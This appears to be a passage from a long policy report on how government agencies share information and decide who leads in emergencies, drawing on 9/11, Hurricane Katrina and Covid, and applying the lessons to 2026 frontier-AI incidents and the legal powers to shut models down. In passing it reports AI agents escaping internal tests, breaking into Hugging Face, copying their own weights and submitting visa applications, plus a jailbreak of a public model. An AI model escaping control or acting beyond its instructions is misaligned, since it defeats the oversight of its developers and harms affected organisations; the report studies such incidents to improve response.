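The clearest example of secrecy is a CIA briefing on 5 July 2001, at the height of that summer's warnings. The CIA briefed domestic agencies on the al Qaeda threat, including the immigration service, the Coast Guard, Customs and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Attendees remembered being told not to pass the information on, and understood that they could brief their bosses but not alert their field offices. A White House official remembered a looser instruction, to do what they could within the rules on classified material. The immigration service's representative asked for a summary she could send to the field but, according to the 9/11 Commission, never received one.

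Mihdhar had entered the country the day before. A general warning would probably not have helped an inspector find him afterwards, since his name was not yet on the watchlist. But nobody had described the threat to immigration officers in the field, so they could hardly look for signs of it.

The case of Zacarias Moussaoui shows how the head of an agency can receive important information without recognizing its significance. Moussaoui, an al Qaeda recruit, had been taking lessons on a Boeing 747 simulator in Minnesota, though he knew little about flying. On 23 August, CIA director George Tenet received a briefing on him titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". Tenet had spent the summer warning of a major attack, but he saw no link between Moussaoui and al Qaeda. He considered it the FBI's case and did not raise it with the White House or the FBI.

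*Foresight — and Hindsight*, which reproduces passages from the Commission's report, traces this to the failure of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center to list the signs that would precede an attack using aircraft, such as suspected terrorists training on large jets. Nobody had told the people who sorted reports to look for such signs, so neither Moussaoui's arrest nor a July memo from an FBI agent in Phoenix stood out. The memo warned that Bin Ladin might be sending students to American flight schools. Hindsight makes these clues look more obvious than they were. The Phoenix agent was thinking mainly of bombs on aircraft, and the Commission doubted that acting on his memo would have uncovered the plot.

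### Experiments on what groups leave unsaid

Psychologists have produced a similar failure in small groups that have no secrets to protect. In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced a method known as the hidden profile. They gave groups of four students descriptions of three candidates for student president, one of whom was clearly the best. The students were free to tell each other everything. More than four in five groups chose the best candidate when every student had all the facts, but fewer than one in four did when each student had only some of them and that candidate's strengths were spread across the group.

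*Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives an example in which three people must decide whether a suspect is guilty. All three know the same two pieces of incriminating evidence, and each also knows one piece of exonerating evidence that the others do not. Each person therefore sees two reasons to convict and one to acquit, although the group as a whole has three reasons to acquit. They would vote to convict, but if they first shared all their evidence, it would favour acquittal.

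Groups often fail to share facts that only some members know. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* explains that facts everyone knows are more likely to come up and to be repeated. This is partly because a fact that three people know has three chances of being mentioned. People also tend to argue for the choice they favoured when they arrived, which they based on the shared facts.

In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod pooled 65 hidden-profile studies of more than 3,000 groups. Groups whose information was split among members were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information. They also mentioned far more of the shared facts than the unshared ones. Adding people to the meeting may not help. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing in a naturalistic group*, larger groups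 talked longer and spent more of that time on shared information, but did not necessarily bring out more unshared facts or make better decisions.

The figure of eight does not measure how often agencies fail. Experimenters design these puzzles so that the shared facts mislead, which real evidence may not do. Lumen Learning's *Group Decision Making*, a textbook chapter, adds that laboratory groups usually get more information than they would have in real life, so the results may not carry over. Agencies also have weeks instead of minutes, searchable files, and staff whose job is to look for connections. But they face secrecy rules and rival departments, which students in a laboratory do not.

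The experiments show that putting the right people in one room, with permission to talk, is not enough to make them share what they know. The June 2001 meeting in New York resembled a hidden profile, although Dave also believed he wasn't allowed to speak. Someone chairing the meeting could have asked each person in turn what they knew about the men in the photographs. Dave might have refused to answer, but the investigators would then have known there was something to ask the CIA about.

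### Warnings before 6 January 2021

Congress tried to fix these problems in 2004. The Center for Public Integrity recounts that lawmakers created a Director of National Intelligence to coordinate the intelligence agencies, wrote the National Counterterrorism Center into law, and ordered a government-wide system for sharing terrorism information. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), founded in 2002, had its own intelligence office, which exchanged information with state and local police.

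The attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 tested how well domestic agencies share information. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed ten of them and found that all ten had identified potential threats of violence beforehand (*Capitol Attack*, 2023). The FBI and the Capitol Police had identified credible threats. However, the FBI and the DHS intelligence office did not consistently follow their own procedures for handling tips. The DHS office failed to send some of its reports to certain police forces. The Capitol Police did not give threat reports to their own front-line officers.

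Some of the causes were mundane. A social media company had been sending warnings to one contact at a small FBI office in Austin, Texas. The office did not properly process about 30% of them, and some of the emails went to the contact's junk folder. The FBI now handles such warnings under the procedures of its national tip centre, which logs and tracks them.

DHS provides the best-documented case of reluctance. Officials in its intelligence office told GAO that they had hesitated to report on the threats to the Capitol because of the scrutiny their reporting on other events had drawn in 2020, which included an outcry over reports the office compiled on journalists. Officials who had just seen colleagues criticised for reporting too much could reasonably think it safer to hold back.

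GAO did not find that better sharing would have stopped the attack. All five agencies that received recommendations have carried them out, though DHS took until 2025. By then the office had new rules that set out what its staff may collect and whom they must tell, and that require legal and privacy checks. If the rules work, staff will have less need to guess what might get them into trouble.

### Where information about AI could get stuck

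The same legal problem could arise with the developer's logs. Suppose FBI agents obtain them with a grand jury subpoena, and an engineer at CAISI needs them to work out what else the AI agent could do. Grand jury secrecy is a real rule, but before 2001 some FBI offices applied it to much of what an investigation turned up, even though it covered only the small part that prosecutors had presented to a grand jury. California's public-records exemption for incident reports could cause similar confusion if a cautious official took it as a reason not to show a report to the FBI.

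Secrecy will probably be a bigger obstacle. The June 2026 order made the government's tests of models' hacking ability classified. A test could reveal, for example, that a model is unusually good at getting through one kind of remote-access software. The people who most need to know this during an incident may be the security staff of a hospital or a small software firm, and few of them have clearances. Gold reported in *‘It feels like early COVID’* that officials were already arguing about secrecy in August. Some wanted to route testing through the NSA, while others said the agency's rules for sensitive information would complicate the work.

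The NSA also appears to know more about unreleased models than the published process suggests. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the agency examines these models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If one of those models later escaped from a test, responders at other agencies might not know what had worried the NSA about it.

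The best recent example of the trade-off involves AI research on encryption, though it was not an AI incident, since no system did harm or exceeded its instructions. In the summer of 2026, according to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google began telling the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) later said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The NSA asked the companies to pause the work. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report, dates Anthropic's pause to October and Google's to November. The request became public only in early December.

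The companies promptly told the government, and the right agencies heard. Almost everyone else who depends on encryption had to wait until 2 December, when federal agencies urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and does not share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended. A bank or a hospital that had known in the summer could have started planning then. But officials feared that China might steal the work and build on it, and other code-breakers would have learned from even a vague warning that there was something to find.

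The public warning was also inconsistent. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) describes two federal notices issued on the same day. In one, three bodies including the NSA saw no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the NSA alone called the discoveries a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information. Both can be true if the danger is serious but some time away, but a security manager who read only one notice could still have misjudged how urgently to act.

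The NSA is considering a rule that would give it the first look at any significant AI code-breaking result, according to The Jerusalem Post. Companies would then know which agency to contact first. The NSA would also be the first to decide whether to share the result, and because it both protects and breaks codes, it may have reasons to keep a weakness secret. Reuters could not establish whether the rule would be compulsory or which agency would enforce it.

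Other cases depend on whether anyone notices a connection between separate events. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, and a network fault at the FAA caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a link or a cyberattack. The Director of National Intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to hurried patching of software flaws, many of which AI has helped to find.

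A bank can usually work out why its own system failed, but somebody has to compare its evidence with Microsoft's and the FAA's to rule out a common cause. Some of the NSA's evidence is presumably classified. The November failures seem not to have had a common cause. But if an AI agent were moving between companies, each company might see only an ordinary fault or a stolen password, just as Hugging Face and OpenAI each saw only part of the July break-in.

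Reluctance is harder to document in AI because the key decisions are recent, but CAISI's staff have had a lesson similar to the one at DHS. In May, according to Gold, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. Days later it deleted the announcement at the White House's request, and the White House then kept CAISI out of interagency meetings. Staff who have been told to step back may hesitate to send an unwelcome finding to another department.

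### Shared offices, shareable summaries and fusion centres

The oldest remedy is to put people from different agencies in the same office. In joint terrorism task forces, FBI agents work with local police and officers from other federal agencies. The FBI set up the first one in New York in 1980, and there were 34 by September 2001.

The Minneapolis task force shows what agencies can achieve when they already work together. When the FBI opened its case on Moussaoui on 15 August 2001, its agents doubted that they had enough evidence to hold him for a crime. The task force included an officer from the immigration service, so no one had to find out whom to call. The service could arrest Moussaoui at once for overstaying his visa. It did, and by 17 August there was a signed deportation order.

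The arrangement worked less well beyond Minneapolis. FBI headquarters would not let the agents send their full report to the FAA. The supervisor sent the case agent to the local FAA office to fill the gaps, but the FAA seems to have done nothing with what he told them. The 9/11 Commission also found that most task forces were short of staff and followed local priorities, and that many state and local bodies saw little point in assigning someone full-time.

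John and Mary were each on loan to the other's agency, and their exchange eventually exposed the trail. But nobody was assigned to follow it, and Mary did the reading in her spare time. A joint AI office with staff from the NSA, CISA, CAISI and the FBI would need to assign named people to compare reports and give them time to do it. Frontier developers have the logs, so they would probably have to send engineers too.

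When an agency writes a secret report, it can write an unclassified summary at the same time for people who are not cleared to read the report. Intelligence officers call the line between the two a tear line, because the reader can detach the shareable part. The 9/11 Commission recommended that reports begin with the most shareable version of the information and keep sources and methods separate. A classified test of an AI model could come with a page that lists the signs of an attack by that model and the defences that stopped it, without explaining how the testers got it to attack.

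Summaries can leave out the most important point. On 4 September 2001 FBI headquarters sent the known facts about Moussaoui to six agencies, including the CIA and the FAA. The message included an FAA comment that Middle Eastern students often attended American flight schools, but left out the case agent's view that Moussaoui was planning to hijack a plane. That view might have made the agencies act. A summary about an AI system should therefore include what the testers fear might happen, marked as opinion, and a phone number for questions.

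Fusion centres are shared offices that state and local governments set up after 2001, with federal money, to pool reports from police, federal agencies and sometimes companies. In October 2012 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a critical review of what the centres had sent to Washington. In 13 months the DHS staff at the centres had drafted 610 reports. Reviewers cancelled 188 of them, nearly a third, often because they contained nothing useful or might have violated people's civil liberties. Many of the rest had nothing to do with terrorism. The subcommittee found no report that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped to stop an active plot. DHS could only estimate its spending on the centres, with figures ranging from $289 million to $1.4 billion.

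DHS called the review outdated and misleading, and supporters argued that it ignored the centres' help to local police. That help is a fair reason not to judge the centres only by what they sent to Washington. But the centres were supposed to warn of terrorism, and the review found that staff had produced hundreds of reports without doing so. An AI reporting centre could fail in the same way if it collected reports of every unusual event without deciding in advance which ones needed a response.

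### The case against sharing everything

Officials in 2001 already had more warnings than they could follow up. The 9/11 Commission counted more than 40 articles related to Bin Ladin in the president's daily intelligence briefings between 20 January and 10 September. On 24 May alone, counterterrorism officials were dealing with alleged plots in Yemen and Italy and a possible cell in Canada. The FBI's head of counterterrorism said he wished he had had 500 analysts looking at Bin Ladin threat information instead of two, and sending those two more reports would not have helped much.

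Wider access also makes leaks easier. After 2001 the State Department put many diplomatic cables on a classified network that hundreds of thousands of people could use. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, copied about 250,000 of them and gave them to WikiLeaks. The department then cut the network's access to its cable database, so people who had been using the cables properly lost them too. A leaked AI test report could do more direct damage if it explained how to make a model break into a certain kind of network. That is a good reason to restrict the method, but a weaker reason to withhold the name of the software that needs repair.

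The third objection is privacy, which the wall was originally meant to protect. If prosecutors could freely use intelligence warrants, they could search people without showing evidence of a crime. Developers' logs raise a similar problem because they can contain customers' private conversations. An agency that received all the logs after every incident would be collecting information on people who had nothing to do with the incident. A developer can often avoid this by handing over only the commands the agent ran, the addresses it contacted, and when it did so. When a break-in starts from an internal test, as the one in July did, the logs may contain few customer conversations.

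## Who is in charge, and who can order an AI system stopped

Even if every agency had the same facts about an AI incident, someone would still have to decide what to do and get a company to do it. That takes a coordinator who gets the agencies to follow one plan and settles their disagreements, someone with the legal power to give orders, and experts who can predict what an order would achieve. In aviation, the FAA employs engineers who understand aircraft, and it can ground a type of aircraft it considers unsafe. No American agency has both the experts and the legal power for AI. In 2026, the NSA and CAISI had the testers, while Commerce had the export-control power that the government used.

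Governments often name a lead agency to direct or coordinate the response to a type of emergency. Some lead agencies can give orders, but others can only call meetings.

### Rival officials after Hurricane Katrina

Hurricane Katrina struck Louisiana on 29 August 2005. Levees gave way, most of New Orleans flooded, and more than a thousand people died. Under the National Response Plan, then eight months old, the Secretary of Homeland Security, Michael Chertoff, was responsible for coordinating the federal response. A House select committee investigated what went wrong and published *A Failure of Initiative* in February 2006. The Senate's homeland security committee published the report of its own investigation, *Hurricane Katrina: A Nation Still Unprepared*, in May.

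The plan provided for two senior federal officials at the scene. Under the Stafford Act, the main disaster-relief law, a Federal Coordinating Officer could assign work to other agencies and commit federal money to it. A Principal Federal Official represented the Secretary and was supposed to coordinate everyone, but could not give orders to the Federal Coordinating Officer.

Chertoff made Michael Brown, the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), his Principal Federal Official on Tuesday evening, about 36 hours after landfall. The House committee concluded that Chertoff should have filled the post on Saturday, two days before the storm, with someone who had completed the training for it. Brown had not completed it. He mostly bypassed Chertoff and dealt with White House aides, and later told senators that going through the department would have wasted his time.

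Vice Admiral Thad Allen of the Coast Guard replaced Brown on 9 September. Later that month the administration also made Allen the coordinating officer for the affected states, so he could both coordinate the response and assign the work. Congress later barred the department from funding the Principal Federal Official post in disasters declared under the Stafford Act.

Law enforcement had a similar problem. The plan made the Justice Department and Homeland Security jointly responsible for federal law enforcement help, and the Senate committee found that they still had not settled which department was in the lead well after landfall. Some of the officers who arrived later that week were caught up in what the committee called a pointless turf war.

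The plan's Catastrophic Incident Annex, which allowed federal agencies to send help without waiting for states to ask, was never used. Department officials argued that the annex was meant for disasters that strike without warning, and forecasters had been tracking Katrina for days. The House committee thought Chertoff should have invoked it anyway. A similar argument could delay an AI response if a plan covered "attacks" and officials had to decide whether an agent's escape from a test counted as one.

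Leadership was only one cause of the Hurricane Katrina disaster. The levees were also weak, the city ordered its evacuation late, and FEMA was short of staff. The Coast Guard rescued more than 33,000 people, largely because its local commanders acted without waiting for anyone to sort out the chain of command. They already had the helicopters, the training and the authority to use them. An agency responding to an AI incident usually can't do anything comparable without a developer's cooperation.

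### Why one lead ministry was not enough in the pandemic

Britain entered the Covid-19 pandemic with a clear lead ministry, the Department of Health and Social Care. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, *The Resilience and Preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024), found that the lead-ministry model was fundamentally unsuited to emergencies that affect the whole of government.

The health ministry understood disease better than any other ministry, but the pandemic also closed schools, borders, courts and businesses. Other ministries were responsible for those, and the health ministry could not direct them or make them prepare. The inquiry recommended abolishing the lead-ministry model for emergencies on this scale. The Cabinet Office, which works across ministries on behalf of the prime minister, would lead the preparations instead. It would check other ministries' plans and take unresolved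 problems to a single cabinet-level committee.

This recommendation was about preparing for emergencies, and moving leadership to the centre does not guarantee good decisions during one. The same inquiry's second report, published in 2025, described a toxic and chaotic culture at the centre of the British government during the pandemic.

The distinction between narrow and broad emergencies applies fairly well to AI. If an AI agent broke into one software firm, a single lead agency could manage the case and call on others for help. If AI agents disrupted banks, hospitals and power companies in the same week, a cyber agency would have much the same trouble as the health ministry. The Treasury would worry about payments and the health department about patients, and neither would take orders from CISA. A plan would need to specify when leadership moves from the agency to the White House, and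 who decides.

### The American dispute, April to December 2026

The quarrel over who should lead on AI became urgent in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too good at finding software flaws to release publicly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks the same day. Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in government, points out in *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* that the Treasury had barely been involved in AI policy six months earlier.

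The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* describes three groups that disagreed over AI oversight. Commerce wanted to build on CAISI's voluntary testing agreements with companies. National security officials wanted intelligence agencies to evaluate models before release, and the Office of the National Cyber Director proposed a large testing centre under the Director of National Intelligence. Commerce officials objected that companies would stop cooperating voluntarily if intelligence agencies ran the tests, and that other countries would regard the results as weaponised. Aides close to the industry thought any regulation would slow American companies down.

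The dispute became visible in May, when CAISI took down its announcement of new testing agreements. CNN's Gold reported that the White House had told CAISI the announcement would conflict with a planned executive order. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* cites a source who said CAISI's staff got no explanation. Both accounts could be true if the White House gave its reason only to CAISI's leaders. In the same weeks, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested that future AI models might go through an approval process like the one for drugs. Other officials, including the chief of staff, quickly played the idea down, and Hassett later said nobody was proposing a giant new bureaucracy.

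Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but cancelled at the last minute, saying he worried that it could weaken America's lead. The Next Web reported that this draft would have given CAISI a formal mandate, so the White House had apparently hidden work that it was about to endorse. The Brennan Center says an earlier version allowed 90 days for government review. The order Trump signed on 2 June cut this to 30 days and gave CAISI no such mandate. Horizon noted that OpenAI was among those arguing that a civilian agency should do the evaluations.

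Even after the order, Gold's sources still saw little agreement at the end of August on who was ultimately responsible for AI oversight. Some officials had suggested moving CAISI to another department or into the White House.

In the last week of September, the heads of several AI companies met at the White House and signed a voluntary accord that Trump has called "morally binding". On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists its leading members besides Clayton as Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

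The body has more political weight than any earlier one in the dispute, but its leaders have few of the relevant legal powers. Clayton, who chairs it, coordinates the intelligence agencies and cannot order an American company to turn a model off. Ferguson's commission can investigate companies and take them to court. Michael influences what the Pentagon buys, and Kupor can help agencies hire. None of the four runs Commerce, the FBI or CISA.

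The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October. Semafor's Gold reported that the task force commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control of models. According to Stan, Michael will build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, while Clayton and the National Cyber Director run a working group on the September accord. The leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but the meeting did not discuss any new rules or laws to enforce that. The group's first case, an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, did not clearly fall to any agency's cyber team.

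CISA's absence matters most for incidents that reach hospitals, utilities and banks. It has contacts with all of them, and experts told Geller that the task force could struggle to work with them without CISA. In early November the Justice Department created its own AI task force to coordinate its criminal and civil cases and act as its main link to Clayton's group (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

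On 12 November the White House task force discussed how to get critical industries to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, which is close to work CISA already does. Constantin (2026) noted in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* that the 2015 law protecting companies that share information about cyber threats expires in December.

In late November the White House described its work on modernising federal systems as a "coordinated, whole-of-government effort" (*President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure*, 2026). Who leads in an incident is still undecided. Wasinger and Yang (2026), in *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, wrote that the task force's remit reportedly includes how Washington should respond to AI incidents, but its recommendations are not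 due until February.

### How Commerce stopped Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic is the clearest case so far of the US government forcing a frontier model offline. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5, with safeguards that restricted its use for hacking.

The order began with a warning from Amazon, an Anthropic investor that also makes its own models, which told officials about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Amazon took the concern to Treasury Secretary Bessent, who already knew about Mythos because large banks planned to use it, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*. This was reasonable, since the Treasury had just received a share of the testing work. But the Treasury could not restrict the model, and Commerce, which could, had no assigned role in testing it.

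Anthropic received the directive, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Axios reported that the company had 90 minutes to comply. The directive covered access by any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice. The company therefore turned off both models for everyone.

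Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that in the demonstration it reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. But according to CyberScoop's *Where's the Trump administration line on AI regulation?*, the private-sector reports behind the decision described abilities already available in older commercial, open-source and Chinese models.

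The government may have had evidence it did not share. Mayer Brown thought the public record gave some factual basis for the government's concern about foreign military intelligence, given what these models could reportedly do.

It is unclear who checked Amazon's claim before the letter went out. Anthropic said that the US government, the British AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards before its launch, so some officials already knew how the safeguards worked. But the main public accounts do not mention the NSA, CISA or CAISI assessing the jailbreak itself. One person familiar with the case told Axios that an agreed scale for the severity of jailbreaks might have made export controls unnecessary (Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*). Without one, officials and Anthropic could reach opposite conclusions about the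 same technique.

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Applying one to every foreigner in the world was new. The letter relied on one provision that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and another that covers exports that might end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

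The directive was also poorly suited to the problem. It did not restrict Americans, though an American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. Americans lost access to the models only because Anthropic could not separate them from its foreign customers in time.

Commerce relaxed the directive in stages. In a second letter on 26 June, it allowed certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, but did not address Fable 5. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, records that Commerce ended the directive on 30 June. It had lasted 18 days. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The end of the directive may have left the court with nothing to decide.

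Mayer Brown, writing in June, dates the executive order to 2 June and the export controls to 12 June. The Brennan Center and Just Security, also writing that month, give the same sequence. Commerce therefore acted outside a process that the president had just ordered but that was not yet running. Gold's account for CNN puts the export controls first, which would make them an improvised response by a government with no process at all.

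A similar uncertainty arose a few weeks later. The White House asked OpenAI to limit the first release of its new model, GPT-5.6, to partners known to the government. OpenAI negotiated with officials and then released the model widely. The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the decision. If the model had then caused serious harm, it would have been hard to establish which official, if any, was responsible for allowing the release.

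### Which powers could compel a shutdown

No federal law gives an official a general power to order an AI system stopped. To stop one, the government would have to adapt a power that Congress wrote for another purpose.

| Power | Who can use it | What it could achieve | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Commerce | Cut off foreign users and foreign staff | Does not reach use by Americans |
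| Emergency economic powers | The president | Block dealings that involve foreign interests | The threat must come largely from abroad |
| Defense Production Act | The president | Redirect computing capacity, demand information | Meant to increase production |
| Federal court order | Justice Department, FTC | Halt unlawful conduct, seize servers | Needs a broken law and a willing judge |
| State law | Attorneys general, governors | Fines, lawsuits, emergency orders | State AI laws contain no shutdown power |
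| CISA directive | CISA | Make civilian agencies disconnect a system | Does not bind companies |

Export controls have worked once, but Mayer Brown identifies two weaknesses that a developer could raise in court. Commerce had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export. A bill before Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests some legislators think it lacks that power now.

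The controls would work only indirectly against an agent that had escaped from an internal test. A ban on access by foreign employees might disrupt work enough to make the developer stop the test, but it could also shut out engineers the developer needed to investigate the escape.

The main emergency economic law is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. It lets the president block transactions in which a foreign person has an interest, once he has declared a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States. The law could be used against a Chinese model that was attacking American companies, but it would be hard to apply to an OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face from a server in the United States. It also exempts "informational materials", such as books and films. Federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked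 Trump's attempt to ban TikTok in 2020, and an AI company would probably argue that it covers its model's output too.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other work and direct how scarce materials are distributed. A president could try to move computing capacity away from a dangerous model by claiming that capacity for defence, but nobody has tested this reading of the act. President Biden used the act's section on gathering information to make developers report safety tests, which Republicans and the industry regarded as overreach. Axios reported that, as of July, Trump had not invoked the act against AI companies.

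In 2011 a federal judge allowed the Justice Department to replace the servers controlling Coreflood, a network of infected computers, and to send the malware a command to stop. A judge could plausibly approve something similar against a runaway AI agent, or order a cloud company to switch off the machines the agent was using. Judges can grant urgent orders within a day. But the government must usually show that somebody is breaking a specific law, and computer-crime law generally requires intent, which would be hard to show in a control incident. The FTC could instead argue that careless testing was an unfair business practice, but that would probably take longer to prove.

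State officials face similar limits. California's SB 53 provides for reports and fines. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down promptly. California is asking a court to impose changes on OpenAI, but it filed the case four months after the July break-in. The governor can commandeer private property in a declared emergency. Using that power on a frontier model would be legally untested, and the state would need engineers who knew how to shut the system down safely.

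The European Union has a more direct power: since August 2026 the Commission has been able to tell the maker of a general-purpose model to restrict it, withdraw it or recall it from the European market, and to fine a company that refuses. This power would have covered something like the Fable case, but it would be harder to use against an unreleased model in an American laboratory. Britain has a broad emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act of 2004, which lets ministers make temporary regulations in a crisis, though these lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them. Ministers did not use the act even during the pandemic, and most frontier models run on computers outside Britain.

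In the first hour of an incident, an American official would probably phone the developer and ask it to stop the system. When the NSA asked AI companies to pause their research on encryption, Anthropic and Google did. A request works if the company agrees that there is a danger and still controls the system. If the company refused, a legal order would help. Neither a request nor an order to the developer would stop an agent that had copied its own weights to computers the developer did not control. The government would then have to find those computers and get their owners, or a court, to shut them down.

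### The argument for several agencies and a flexible process

Responding to criticism that nobody is in charge, administration officials told CNN's Gold that several departments should be involved because AI affects so many industries. Defenders of the administration's approach add that the technology is changing quickly, so a fixed system of rules could soon be out of date.

Britain's experience in the pandemic shows that one specialist department can do little when an emergency spreads into fields that other departments run. Horizon notes that cybersecurity specialists are prominent now because recent models are good at hacking. If the next alarming advance is in biology, health agencies will need a larger role. A law that made CISA the permanent lead for every AI incident might put the wrong experts in charge of an outbreak that someone started with a model's help.

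A government can involve many agencies and still name one official to settle their disputes. The Covid inquiry proposed stronger leadership from the centre because so many ministries were involved. The American response plan in 2005 also involved many agencies, and the Justice Department and Homeland Security spent part of the week after Hurricane Katrina arguing over which of them led the police work. The Super Intelligence Force could become that central leader because it answers directly to the president, but so far its published tasks are mostly to advise, set up reporting and meet companies.

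Speed is the best argument for flexibility. Jordan Rae Kelly, who worked on cyber incidents at the White House in Trump's first term, told CyberScoop that older procedures no longer suit flaws that AI finds in seconds and attackers exploit in minutes. She was referring to agencies' debates over whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for their own use, which could take days or weeks. Kelly saw merit in the administration's current position but did not think it had been clear. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the negotiations over GPT-5.6 "a very productive process", but he needed the government's goodwill.

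The improvised process behind the Fable directive took two models offline within hours, which a formal process might not have done. Reversing the decision took another 18 days, although Anthropic had disputed the evidence on the first evening. If the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic believed, the government shut out hospitals, banks and security teams that were using the models for defence. If it was as serious as Commerce feared, the order still left other companies' models with similar abilities online. Either way, a check by the NSA or CAISI before or soon after the order could have helped, and officials could have arranged one without fixed rules.

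Flexibility also makes it harder for companies to report problems. Amazon could reach the Treasury Secretary directly, but a small security firm that found the same jailbreak would have had to guess whether to call CISA, CAISI, the NSA or the FBI, and would probably have waited longer for an answer. Because the government did not explain its choice of Anthropic, some people also suspected that it was punishing the company for its quarrel with the Pentagon, which the administration's allies denied. Developers with the same suspicion may be slower to volunteer bad news about their own models.

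## How delays add up as a case passes between agencies

When one agency passes a case to another, somebody has to notice it, understand it and decide what to do. Each handoff may take only minutes, but together they can use up all the time available to respond. Few emergencies leave records precise enough to measure these delays. The attacks of 11 September 2001 did, because air traffic and military staff were logging events and talking on taped lines.

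### The four hijackings, minute by minute

The FAA ran air traffic control that morning, and NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, had the fighter jets. The first chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report gives these times for the four flights:

| Flight | Likely takeover | Controllers suspect a hijacking | Air defence hears | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 8:14 | 8:25 (11 minutes later) | 8:38 (13 minutes later) | 8:46 |
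| United 175 | 8:42–8:46 | 8:55 (9–13 minutes later) | 9:03 (8 minutes later) | 9:03 |
| American 77 | 8:51–8:54 | 9:21 (27–30 minutes later) | 9:34, as missing (13 minutes later) | 9:37 |
| United 93 | 9:28 | 9:32 (4 minutes later) | 10:07 (35 minutes later) | 10:03 |

None of the four notices came through the official channel. Under the procedure, a controller would tell a supervisor, and managers would pass the news up to FAA headquarters. Headquarters would ask the Pentagon's command centre for a fighter escort, the command centre would seek approval from the Defense Secretary's office, and the order would then go down through NORAD's headquarters and its regional command to the local air defence sector. The procedure involved about seven handoffs and was based on the assumption that the hijacked plane would be easy to find and that there would be time for every handoff.

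The FAA's Boston centre skipped most of these steps and phoned the air defence sector directly. The sector's commander, Colonel Robert Marr, asked his superior, Major General Larry Arnold, for permission to launch two fighters. Arnold recalled replying, "go ahead and scramble them, and we'll get authorities later." The jets took off at 8:53, about six minutes after American 11 hit the World Trade Center, and nobody could tell the pilots where to go.

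The other three cases went worse, each for a different reason. A manager in New York tried to tell the regional managers about United 175, but they were discussing a hijacked plane, presumably American 11, and refused to be disturbed. Controllers in Indianapolis thought American 77 had crashed, and searched to the west while it flew east. The air defenders learned that American 77 was missing only because they happened to phone the FAA's Washington centre about another aircraft.

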